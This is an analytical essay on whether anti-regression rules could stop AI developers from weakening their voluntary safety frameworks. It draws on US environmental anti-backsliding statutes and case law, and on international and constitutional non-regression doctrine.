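# Preventing backsliding in AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

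## Safety frameworks and rules against lowering protection

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves and can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced material changes to existing commitments across successive versions and found that about three quarters of them weakened or removed the commitment.

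A similar problem arose earlier in environmental and labour law. A government that has cleaned up a river or shortened the working day may later come under pressure to reverse some of that progress, and legislators, treaty negotiators and courts have made rules to prevent or slow such reversals. These rules are called "anti-backsliding" in US statutes and "non-regression" in international and French law. This section uses "anti-regression rule" for both. Whether such a rule could hold an AI developer to its earlier promises depends first on what the developer has promised.

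### What a framework contains

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe frameworks in which developers "pre-commit to safety measures conditional on crossing specific dangerous capability thresholds". The basic unit is thus an if-then commitment. An invented one might read:

> Before every release, and every three months during training, we will test whether a model can guide a person with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen. If it can, we will not release it until our filters stop at least 99% of expert testers' attempts to get that help. If we cannot build such filters, we will stop training more capable models until we can.

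The capability threshold here is the ability to guide the biology graduate. The test is the regular check for that ability, and the safeguard is a set of filters that stop 99 attempts in 100. The consequence is no release and, in the worst case, no further training. A developer could weaken the commitment by raising the threshold from guiding a graduate to meeting a professional virologist's needs, testing only every six months, accepting filters that stop 90 attempts in 100, or removing the consequence. It could also change "will" to "may" without changing any of the numbers. Zhu counts any statement that binds the developer to a practice as a commitment, at any strength from "must" to "may", and considers a change material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, the extent of disclosure or the consequence.

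Real commitments are less precise. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company runs automated tests before deployment and compares the scores with preset levels. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, for instance in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the planned safeguards. The committee judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. At the higher of two thresholds, "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development. Much of the protection therefore depends on how insiders interpret phrases like "sufficiently minimize", and they could interpret them more loosely without changing the framework's text.

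Frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had a passage about updating the framework.

Frameworks also contain statements that do not bind the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists what the company plans to do at each threshold alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, and that the goals in its separate safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". Checking whether Anthropic has lowered a commitment therefore requires first working out which statements were commitments. This describes version 3.4, from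 July 2026, which Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed as the latest in early December.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul summit

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 while advising developers, and Anthropic (2023) announced the first one on 19 September. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good framework should cover: limits on capability, protections, evaluation, a response if protections fall behind, and accountability. Under accountability, METR asked how a developer would ensure that changes to the policy did not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Revision was therefore a concern from the start, but METR's answer was about procedure, and its list did not include a bar on lowering commitments. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them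 to replace regulation. It reworded this point a month later because some readers had feared that it did.

The UK government quickly took up the idea, putting "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for developers in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic welcomed the British interest in a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the company's policy as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and singled out its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI released the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind released its first version on 17 May 2024, according to the version list on its *Frontier safety* page.

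Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not do so, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open about how they carried it out, except for information that would increase risk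 or reveal commercial secrets.

The signatories called these commitments voluntary and said their approaches "may evolve", in which case they would explain the changes in public updates. The Seoul text sets no minimum standard, names no body to hear complaints and includes no penalty. Four more companies joined later. Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists twelve frameworks and six signatories without one. METR's count was still twelve in December 2025.

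### Who may change a framework

Developers control changes to their own safety frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose board members, but the trustees cannot veto changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the changes in a log. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and advises leadership, which decides.

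Other companies' clauses, which METR collected, are mostly less detailed. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them, and Microsoft publishes them "where appropriate". At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has one internal committee propose changes and another approve them, and commits to a yearly external review. The clauses from Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI name no approver.

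Magic, a small company that builds coding models, anticipated that it might raise its capability threshold if public evidence showed that more capable models were safe. It required board approval for that change, with input from outside security and safety advisers. This is the only clause in METR's collection with a procedure specifically for loosening a commitment. The other frameworks don't distinguish between changes that strengthen them and changes that severely weaken them.

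### Six questions to ask of an anti-regression rule

InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, a glossary entry on a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, follows the French jurist Michel Prieur in defining non-regression as a prohibition on "any recession of environmental law or existing levels of environmental protection". Put so generally, the principle decides few cases. What a particular rule does depends on the answers to six questions:

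1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. What is the baseline, the earlier level of protection against which to judge a change?
3. What counts as lowering?
4. Which exceptions apply?
5. Who can complain?
6. What is the remedy?

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on them. Suppose a statute bars an environmental agency from allowing more pollution than before when it renews a factory's river discharge permit. A paper mill's old permit allows 10 kilograms of a chemical a day, and the agency proposes to allow 15.

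The rule binds the agency, while the mill's duties come from its permit. If the mill discharges 12 kilograms under the old permit, it has broken a limit, but no one has lowered protection.

Whether a change counts as a regression depends on the baseline. Suppose a mill has been discharging only 6 kilograms, less than its permit allows. A new limit of 10 kilograms is no regression from the permit, but it may well be one from the actual state of the river. The baseline also matters when a standard changes repeatedly. If a developer lowers the share of attempts its filter must block from 99 in 100 to 97, then 95, then 93, each change is small compared with the previous version, but the total change from the first version is large.

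Raising a mill's daily discharge limit from 10 kilograms to 15 plainly lowers protection. It is harder to say whether the agency has lowered protection if it replaces the daily limit with a monthly average, or allows 15 kilograms but requires the mill to restore a wetland downstream. In the wetland case, someone has to decide whether to compare the old and new permits clause by clause or as a whole. Safety frameworks raise the same difficulty whenever a developer replaces a number with a general standard and says the new standard is better.

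Exceptions, or derogations, might cover a limit based on a miscalculation, or a flood that destroyed the mill's treatment plant. Some safety frameworks also have derogations. OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It may do so only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. A competitor clause like this lets a developer lower protection without amending its framework. In 2023, METR suggested a stricter version in which the developer would first exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

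The statute might let a fishing club downstream challenge the new permit in court, or it might let only the government sue, and the government may not want to sue its own agency. If the club wins, the court might strike down the new permit so that the limit of 10 kilograms stands. It might instead order the agency to give better reasons, or only declare that the agency acted unlawfully. By then, the mill may have been discharging 15 kilograms for years.

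### Banning, justifying, disclosing

Anti-regression rules also differ in strength. Under a ban, the agency may not issue the 15-kilogram permit, even for good reasons, unless an exception applies. Under a duty to justify, it may issue the permit if it gives reasons for the change. Under a duty to disclose, it only has to make public that the limit has risen from 10 to 15 kilograms.

The labels can mislead, because a ban with generous exceptions may constrain an agency less than a duty to justify that a sceptical court enforces. The strength of a duty to justify depends almost entirely on who may reject the reasons. An agency must be able to defend its reasons with evidence if a judge can review them, but if any published paragraph is enough, the duty is little more than a requirement to disclose the change and explain it. The Seoul promise to give reasons for changes is of the weaker kind,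 since nobody is responsible for assessing those reasons.

Disclosing a change to a safety framework protects the public only if other people, such as advocacy groups, journalists or voters, act on it. Developers also differ widely in how much detail they disclose. Anthropic posted a redline for version 3.4 of its policy, which marks every change of wording. The second version of OpenAI's framework lists "key changes" in an appendix, so readers have to find the other changes themselves.

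### Public standards and private promises

These rules are hard to apply to AI mainly because most of them bind states or regulators and protect standards that have the force of law. In the mill example, the legislature made the rule, the agency set the limit, and the mill must keep to it. The mill cannot amend its own permit, and the agency cannot repeal the statute. A developer sets the limit in its own safety framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and can amend it, with no legislature above it unless a statute applies. California and the European Union have begun to attach duties to these documents, but a framework starts as a company's own promise. Anthropic describes its policy as "our voluntary framework", and both Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs a "living document". Prieur, by contrast, sees protective norms as legal rules that no one may revoke.

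The companies' own accountability procedures deal with breaches of a framework, so they do not prevent a company from weakening the framework itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report suspected violations of their frameworks. If a developer has promised to run a certain test before release and releases a model without it, an employee can report the violation. But if the developer first deletes the promise by the proper procedure, it can release the untested model the next day and still comply with its framework. An anti-regression rule would apply to the deletion of the promise.

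Someone would still need standing to object. The fishing club can point to its stretch of river, but the harms in a safety framework are mostly catastrophes that have not happened and would fall on no one in particular. A remedy would also be harder to justify. When a court strikes out a weakened permit, the agency is left with a duty it already had, whereas restoring a deleted commitment would hold a company to something it had never been obliged to offer. The court would need a legal ground for that, perhaps that others had relied on the promise.

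There is a reasonable case for a rule against weakening safety frameworks. METR wanted the adoption of a framework to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would act in the face of danger, and a signal is worth less if the sender can withdraw it whenever it becomes burdensome. The same METR document also contains the best argument against such a rule. METR valued voluntary policies partly because companies could revise them quickly, when the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and might produce constant false alarms. Lowered protection is also harder to identify in AI safety than in pollution control, where a chemist can measure an increase in discharge. When a developer replaces one test for dangerous biology skills with another, even a well-informed outsider may be unable to tell whether it has lowered its standard or corrected a mistake.

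## The court record of anti-backsliding rules in US environmental statutes

Between 1987 and 1996, the US Congress wrote anti-backsliding rules into four laws, covering factory discharges, outdoor air, household appliances and drinking water. The rules bind the agencies that set or approve the standards, and outsiders can sue those agencies. Judges have enforced the rules firmly when an agency replaced a published standard with a plainly weaker one. The rules' power is less clear when an agency delays a standard, withdraws it before publication, asks a court to cancel it or stops enforcing it. The federal government has tried all four since 2025.

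### Renewing a discharge permit

The rule that the imaginary paper mill faced in the previous section closely resembles section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or, in most states, a state agency. The permit lasts up to five years. Originally, the anti-backsliding rules were only in EPA's regulations. Both industrial and environmental groups challenged them in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which upheld them. A 1987 amendment then put the prohibition on backsliding in the Act itself.

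Suppose again that the mill's old permit allows 10 kilograms of a chemical a day and the agency proposes 15. Whether the agency can raise the limit depends first on how the old one was set. EPA may have had no national guideline for paper mills at the time, so an engineer at the agency judged what the available technology could achieve. If EPA later publishes a guideline that would allow this mill 12 kilograms, the agency can't use the guideline as a reason to raise the limit.

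Alternatively, the agency may have chosen 10 kilograms to protect the river. EPA guidance calls the prohibition here "conditional", because the agency may relax the limit if doing so complies with section 303(d)(4). If the river fails its quality standard, the relaxed limits, taken together, must still bring it up to the standard. If the river already meets the standard, the change must fit the state's policy against degrading clean water.

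Section 402(o), which the U.S. Code places at 33 U.S.C. 1342(o), also has a list of exceptions. The examples below are invented.

| Exception | Would probably qualify | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Altered facility | The mill adds a second paper machine, which increases its waste | The mill replaces worn pumps with the same model |
| New information | Later sampling shows that the untreated waste always held twice as much of the chemical as anyone knew | EPA revises its regulations or adopts a new test method |
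| Mistake in a limit that rested on the agency's technical judgment | The engineer used the wrong production figure | A new official would have been less cautious |
| Events beyond the mill's control | A flood destroys the treatment plant, and the mill has no reasonable remedy | The plant fails because the mill neglected it |
| Treatment that falls short | The mill installs and properly runs the required equipment but gets down only to 13 kilograms | The mill never installs the equipment |

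Another exception covers mills that have obtained certain variances under other parts of the Act. Under the exception for new information, an agency generally can't rely on a new division of the river's pollution allowance among dischargers unless that division reduces total pollution and wasn't made possible merely by another factory cutting its discharge for unrelated reasons.

Even when an exception applies, the new limit may not be laxer than the national guideline in force at renewal, which is 12 kilograms for this mill. The agency therefore can't set a limit of 13 kilograms, even if the mill can't get any lower. The agency also may not relax the limit if doing so would make the river violate its quality standard. If the river can absorb only 11 kilograms a day from the mill, the agency can allow at most 11, and its proposal of 15 fails whichever exception it invokes.

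Permit writers decide these questions one permit at a time, and few of their decisions reach a federal appeals court. Reported cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agencies use the exceptions.

### Replacing one ozone standard with another

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and states write plans for meeting them. Congress restricted backsliding in both. Under section 172(e), if EPA relaxes a national limit, areas that had not yet met the old one must have controls "not less stringent" than those that applied before. Under section 110(l), EPA may not approve a change to a state plan that would interfere with meeting the limits or with any other requirement of the Act. Under section 193, a state may modify controls that date from before 15 November 1990 in areas with polluted air only if the change secures equal or greater cuts in emissions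 of the same pollutant.

Section 193 thus allows trades. For example, a state could drop a vehicle inspection programme if new limits on refineries cut at least as much of the same pollutant. Someone still has to estimate how much each measure reduces emissions, but that is a narrower question than whether the new plan is better overall.

The two best-known court cases arose from changes that tightened a standard. In 1997, EPA concluded that its one-hour ozone limit did not adequately protect health and set a new limit of 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours (D.C. Circuit, 2009). EPA's 2004 rules for the changeover would have given some areas more flexible requirements than Congress had set for ozone and dropped some older controls. South Coast, the air district for greater Los Angeles, sued, as did environmental groups and others. The D.C. Circuit vacated (cancelled) the rules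 in December 2006, but later limited its order to the parts that the challengers had successfully attacked. The court had found in the Act an intent that air quality be "improved until safe and never allowed to retreat thereafter", a line it quoted again in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*.

EPA lowered the ozone limit again in 2008, from 84 parts per billion to 75, and revoked the old limit in March 2015. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018), EPA's grounds were that no area could reach 75 without first reaching 84. That is true, but the old limit came with deadlines, and revoking it meant that areas no longer had to reach 84 by a certain date. EPA also removed controls in what it called orphan areas, which had failed to meet the old limit but which EPA had not designated as failing the new one.

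Environmental groups sued over these changes. E&E News' *In win for greens, court nixes parts of Obama-era ozone rule* reports that South Coast also sued, but to contest a requirement that areas show steady progress towards the 2008 limit. On 16 February 2018, almost three years after EPA issued the rule, the D.C. Circuit decided *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA*. The court agreed that EPA could revoke an outdated limit if adequate anti-backsliding measures were in place, but found that they were not. It vacated the waiver of the old deadlines and the removal of controls on new pollution sources in orphan areas. Power Magazine counted nine parts of the rule that the court struck down.

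An agency can therefore tighten the headline number and still lower protection by changing the dates and controls attached to it. Comparing 84 with 75 would not have shown the changes at issue in the 2018 case.

### The air-conditioner case

The appliance law has the bluntest text of the four. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), part of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that increases a covered product's maximum allowable energy use or decreases its minimum required efficiency. The provision also restricts increases in the water use allowed for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals. It contains no exception for new information or mistakes.

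The main case concerned central air conditioners. Regulators rate these by SEER, the seasonal energy efficiency ratio, which is the cooling a machine delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. Congress had set a minimum of about 10 in 1987. On 22 January 2001, according to ENR's *Federal Court Overturns DOE Air Conditioner Standard*, the Energy Department published a standard of 13 that the outgoing Clinton administration had developed. The Bush administration postponed it, then replaced it with a standard of 12 in May 2002.

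The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued in June 2001. According to NRDC's *Administration Rollback of Energy Standards Illegal* (2004), its co-petitioners included New York's attorney general, nine other states and consumer groups. The dispute went through a federal district court before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard argument in January 2003. The Second Circuit ruled on 13 January 2004, 31 months after NRDC sued.

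Manufacturers did not have to meet the standard of 13 until January 2006, so the judges had to decide when a standard becomes the baseline. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit held that publication was enough, so the Department of Energy could not weaken the standard "at any point thereafter". The Department of Energy (2004) later accepted that withdrawing 13 and adopting 12 had both broken the law. The ruling came two years before manufacturers had to meet the restored standard, so the slow litigation did little harm.

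### Appliance standards since 2025

On 12 May 2025, the Energy Department announced a much larger rollback, with 24 actions on energy and water efficiency. Most of these had not become law by late August 2026. *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists 21 proposed rules, one request for information and two final rules that had taken effect. One final rule withdrew miscellaneous gas products from the list of covered products, and the other repealed the definition of a showerhead. Neither directly lowered a numerical efficiency standard.

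The department mainly argues that section 6295(o)(1) only prevents it from going below the standards that Congress wrote into the statute, so it may undo anything it added later. On this reading, the Bush administration's air-conditioner standard of 12 would have been lawful, because it was above the 10 that Congress set. The Second Circuit held the opposite, but its decision does not bind other appeals courts.

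Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, raises several objections to the department's reading. The strongest is that the ban covers every "covered product", including products that the department added to the list. Congress never set a number for those products, so their baseline can only be the department's own standard. The next provision in the Act also uses the word "maximum" for standards that the department sets, and the Act's procedure for requesting an amended standard requires the petitioner to show significant energy savings. Before 2024, judges might have deferred to the department's reading if it was merely reasonable, but the department must now persuade them that its reading is the best one, which it seems unlikely to do.

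The department also argues that the ban does not apply to products Congress did not name. That would answer the objection about added products, but it fits poorly with the words "covered product". The department has a better case on dishwashers' water use. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) cites a Fifth Circuit ruling that Congress never gave the department power to regulate water use by dishwashers and washing machines. In September 2025 the Service found no lawsuits against the new proposals. Opponents must normally wait for a final rule, and then have 60 days to file.

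The rollback also has a reasonable policy argument behind it, because the department forecasts the costs and savings of a standard over 30 years, and those forecasts can be wrong. In 2021 it reworked its analysis of one possible standard for industrial pumps and cut the estimated energy savings by about a third. Under the Clean Water Act, new information can sometimes justify a weaker permit, but the appliance law has no such exception. H.R. 4626, which the House of Representatives passed on 24 February 2026, would let the department revoke standards that fail certain tests. The bill went to a Senate committee. Legal Planet argues against such flexibility, saying that a firm ban on weakening standards gives manufacturers a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, because they can't lobby the department for a lower standard instead.

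Congress can also override its own anti-backsliding rule. In 2025 it passed three resolutions that cancelled recently tightened standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigeration.

The department has found other ways to avoid stricter standards without formally lowering a published one. Early in 2025, according to Utility Dive, it withdrew four standards and postponed three. An official had signed one of the four, for electric motors, and it was available to the public, but it had never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Andrew deLaski, who leads the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, an advocacy group, called this "uncharted territory". Under the Second Circuit's ruling, publication fixes the baseline, which suggests that an unpublished standard is not yet protected. However, NRDC and California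 had sued over four standards that the department signed in 2016 but had not published. A federal court ordered the department to issue them, and it did so in January 2020.

A rule the Department of Energy proposed in July 2026 would make it harder to tighten appliance standards. The proposed rule, described in the department's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), would require a new standard to save at least 10% of a product's energy use or pass a high threshold for total savings. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project objects that the new procedures would bind the department when it strengthens a standard but not when it takes other actions. The department is already slow to tighten standards. It reported to Congress in 2021 that 33 rulemakings were late, equal to roughly half its inventory of standards.

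A standard also achieves less if nobody enforces it. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* describes 14 months with little public evidence that the department was enforcing the efficiency programme. The standards remained law throughout this period, which ended on 3 March 2026 when the department sued the manufacturer Friedrich.

States can replace only some of the federal standards that are removed. If the department removes every federal standard for a product, states may regulate it again. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026) lists New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii among the states that have passed backstop laws. But if the department removes only the newest standard and an older, weaker one remains, federal law still blocks states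 from setting their own.

### Asking a court to cancel a standard

An agency that can't lower a standard may still hope that a court will strike it down. In 2023 the Energy Department tightened standards for household furnaces and commercial water heaters. The American Gas Association and energy companies challenged them, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in November 2025, a year after hearing argument. By then a new administration regarded the rules as legally flawed. *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs* (Farah, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the ruling and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider "in light of the position" of the government. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers the order consequential despite its modest form.

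If the D.C. Circuit strikes down the standards, the Secretary will not have prescribed weaker ones, so section 6295(o)(1) seems unlikely to apply. That is not improper when a standard was unlawful, and the 2024 stove standards may be an example. The department issued them without advance notice and comment, and Mississippi and other states sued. In *Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, the Fifth Circuit called the states' objections "well taken" and granted their petition on 11 August 2026. The risk is that an agency will stop defending a sound standard simply because it no longer likes it.

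EPA has attempted something similar with drinking water. In April 2024 it issued the first national limits on PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals, some of which can cause serious illness. The limit for PFOA and PFOS is 4 parts per trillion, according to the law firm MG+M's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* (2026). Four more limits cover other PFAS and their mixtures. The challengers in court are two utility groups (the American Water Works Association and the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies), the National Association of Manufacturers and the chemical company Chemours, according to the utility groups' *Final Opening Brief* (2026).

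In May 2025, EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and that it would drop the other four limits. In September it asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate those four at once, arguing that it had mishandled public comment when it set them.

Community groups opposed the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*. They relied partly on the anti-backsliding rule in the Safe Drinking Water Act, which requires a revised standard to protect people's health at least as well as the one it replaces. They also argued that EPA can't withdraw a final decision to regulate a contaminant. *NRDC v. Regan*, the same court's 2023 decision on the chemical perchlorate, was a useful precedent for that second argument.

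On 21 January 2026, the judges unanimously refused EPA's request. They wrote in their order that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (quoted in Snider 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA’s bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*). EPA then asked the court to separate the disputes over the four limits and put them on hold, which the court refused on 19 March without giving reasons. Both decisions were procedural. The law firm Liskow noted that the January order kept the limits in place while the court considered the case but did not settle whether they were lawful.

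EPA has since turned to ordinary rulemaking. On 18 May 2026, it proposed one rule to rescind the four limits and another to extend the deadline for PFOA and PFOS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The D.C. Circuit did not hear argument on the legality of the 2024 limits until 18 September 2026, more than two years after the first petition.

Both proposals raise questions about the Act's wording. The Act restricts "revisions", so EPA may argue that a complete repeal is not a revision. The Energy Department has hinted at the same argument by questioning whether a rescission is an "amended standard". It would be strange if an agency could abolish a limit that it may not loosen by 1%, but courts sometimes read statutes that literally. The extension would keep the limit at 4 parts per trillion but move the deadline from 2029 to 2031, so some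 people would drink water that exceeds the limit for two more years. The 2018 ozone ruling suggests that judges may treat the removal of a deadline as a loss of protection, though it concerned a different statute.

The D.C. Circuit has also refused the government's request to cancel a stricter limit on soot in outdoor air, and it rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. So a change in the government's position does not automatically defeat a standard, at least in that court.

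### Numbers, public records and plaintiffs

The judges in the air-conditioner case had to decide only whether 12 was lower than 13, not whether 12 was a sensible standard. A numerical baseline lets a court enforce a ban on weakening without expertise in the subject. The drinking-water rule is harder to apply because it requires comparing how well two standards protect health. If EPA replaced one PFAS limit with another and claimed that both protected people equally well, judges would have to weigh scientific evidence about that claim. Some capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks no longer include the numbers they once had, which makes comparison even harder.

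Numerical standards can still be disputed. The Energy Department accepts that 12 is less than 13 but disputes which number is the baseline. How strict a standard is also depends on how compliance is measured. If a new laboratory test gives every air conditioner a higher score, the same minimum becomes easier to meet. Congress anticipated this in the appliance law, which requires the department to adjust a standard if a new test procedure changes the measured efficiency. It dealt with a related problem in the Clean Water Act by excluding new test methods from the "new information" that can justify a weaker permit.

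The public record mattered just as much in these cases. An agency that adopts a national standard publishes the text, the date and its reasons in the Federal Register, usually after taking comments. NRDC could therefore show exactly what the Energy Department had required in January 2001 and what it required in May 2002. The electric-motor standard is in a weaker position because nobody published it in the Federal Register. Discharge permits are also public, so a mill's neighbours can compare the old limit with the proposed one.

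Finally, somebody outside the agency had to be able to sue. Lawyers often credit "citizen suits" for the strength of US environmental law. Strictly, these are suits under provisions such as section 505 of the Clean Water Act, which lets affected citizens sue a polluter for breaking its permit or EPA for neglecting a mandatory duty. Most of the cases in this section were instead petitions for review, which ask a court to examine a new rule. Under the appliance law, anyone a standard will adversely affect may file one. States brought many of these cases alongside private groups, and states have lawyers and budgets that small local groups lack.

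Outsiders matter even more when the government changes sides. In the furnace case, the Energy Department now agrees with the companies that sued it, so someone else has to defend the standards. In the PFAS case, community groups were there to oppose EPA's request. The scope of these rights is in dispute, and Law360's *Top 5 Enviro Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (2026) includes citizens' power to enforce the Clean Air Act among the questions before the courts. The paper mill's neighbours can use a citizen suit to hold the mill to 10 kilograms a day, but they would have to challenge the permit to stop the agency from raising the limit to 15.

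## Constitutional and international courts on environmental non-regression

The anti-backsliding rules in US statutes each protect one kind of standard, such as a discharge limit or an appliance's minimum efficiency. Some courts elsewhere enforce a broader principle, that the state may not reduce environmental protection without a good enough reason. Hungary's Constitutional Court applies it to parliament as well as to the government. French courts apply it mainly to the government and leave parliament much freer. The principle has had little practical effect in international law so far.

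### From social rights to environmental law

The principle grew out of human rights law. Under a 1966 United Nations covenant, states promise to realise economic and social rights, such as the right to health, step by step and as far as their resources allow. A poor country can't quickly build the hospitals that a rich one has, so it is hard to say when a state has broken this promise. It is easier to see when a state has closed hospitals. In 1990, the UN committee that oversees the covenant condemned "any deliberately retrogressive measures".

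The doctrine allows exceptions. According to a UN special rapporteur quoted in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023), a state that deliberately reduces protection must prove that it first carefully considered all the alternatives. It must also prove that the reduction is justified in light of the covenant's other rights and the resources available to it.

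*Non-regression in environmental law* (Prieur, 2012) argues that the doctrine that states may not take back human rights should also protect the environment, since many constitutions now recognise a right to a healthy environment. It also argues that treaties which aim to protect nature implicitly forbid any measure that does the opposite. This second argument is weaker, because a treaty can aim at improvement without making every step back unlawful.

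Prieur observed that governments rarely announce a regression, because they fear the public's reaction. Instead, they limit the public's procedural rights in the name of simplification, or amend a rule so that it no longer works. He proposed that the impact study for every bill or decree include a special chapter showing, with measurable indicators, that the change would not reduce protection.

Prieur and his allies tried to get the non-regression principle into the final text of the UN's Rio+20 conference in June 2012. The Group of 77 developing countries and China proposed it, and the United States, Japan and Canada opposed it. According to *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene* (Pecchioli, 2024), the United States mainly worried that it would constrain Congress. The final text says only that it is "critical that we do not backtrack" from commitments made in Rio in 1992.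 Prieur considered this wording equivalent to the principle. Mitchell and Munro point out that the principle itself is missing from the document. Their reading seems better, since several states had fought to keep the principle out.

### Escazú, Paris and the case for an international principle

The Escazú Agreement of 2018 was the first environmental treaty to name the principle of non-regression. Its parties are Latin American and Caribbean states, and it covers environmental information, public participation and access to justice. Article 3(c) lists non-regression among the principles that should guide the parties in carrying out the agreement. Mitchell and Munro stress that the article states a principle and does not create an operative duty that one state could enforce against another.

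They argue that an international principle of non-regression is emerging unevenly. It has gone furthest in trade and investment treaties, which often forbid states to relax their environmental laws to attract business. In environmental law itself, they call it "largely an unrealised concept", but they expect it to grow as more states accept that a healthy environment is a human right, which the UN Human Rights Council recognised in 2021.

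Governments have been wary of committing to non-regression. When the UN General Assembly discussed a new treaty on environmental principles, China and Colombia asked what a non-regression clause would require. New Zealand and Canada feared that it would lead states to set lower standards to keep their freedom to change them. Mitchell and Munro cite a survey of 193 constitutions that found the principle only in those of France, Belgium, Hungary and several Latin American states.

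Some lawyers see further evidence of a general principle of non-regression in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country writes its own climate pledge, and under article 4.3 each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the current one. The International Court of Justice said in its advisory opinion of July 2025 that a country's successive pledges must become more demanding. Mitchell and Munro deny that article 4.3 reflects a general principle. The negotiating record shows a practical concern. The pledges were together too small to prevent dangerous warming, so the drafters wanted a way to raise them over time.

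Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement is still the closest parallel in this section to an AI safety framework, because each party writes the pledge it must keep. Mitchell and Munro think non-regression clauses may suit treaties of this kind, since they would give each country some confidence that the others' commitments will last. But as Pecchioli notes, the targets are voluntary, so a country can comply with the ratchet on paper by announcing a more ambitious pledge and then not carrying it out.

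A general principle also needs a baseline, and a single policy can contain several. Australia expressed its 2020 renewable energy target both as 20% of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours, a figure based on an overestimate of future demand. It later cut the gigawatt-hour target to 33,000 but kept the 20% target, so whether it lowered its protection depends on which target is the baseline.

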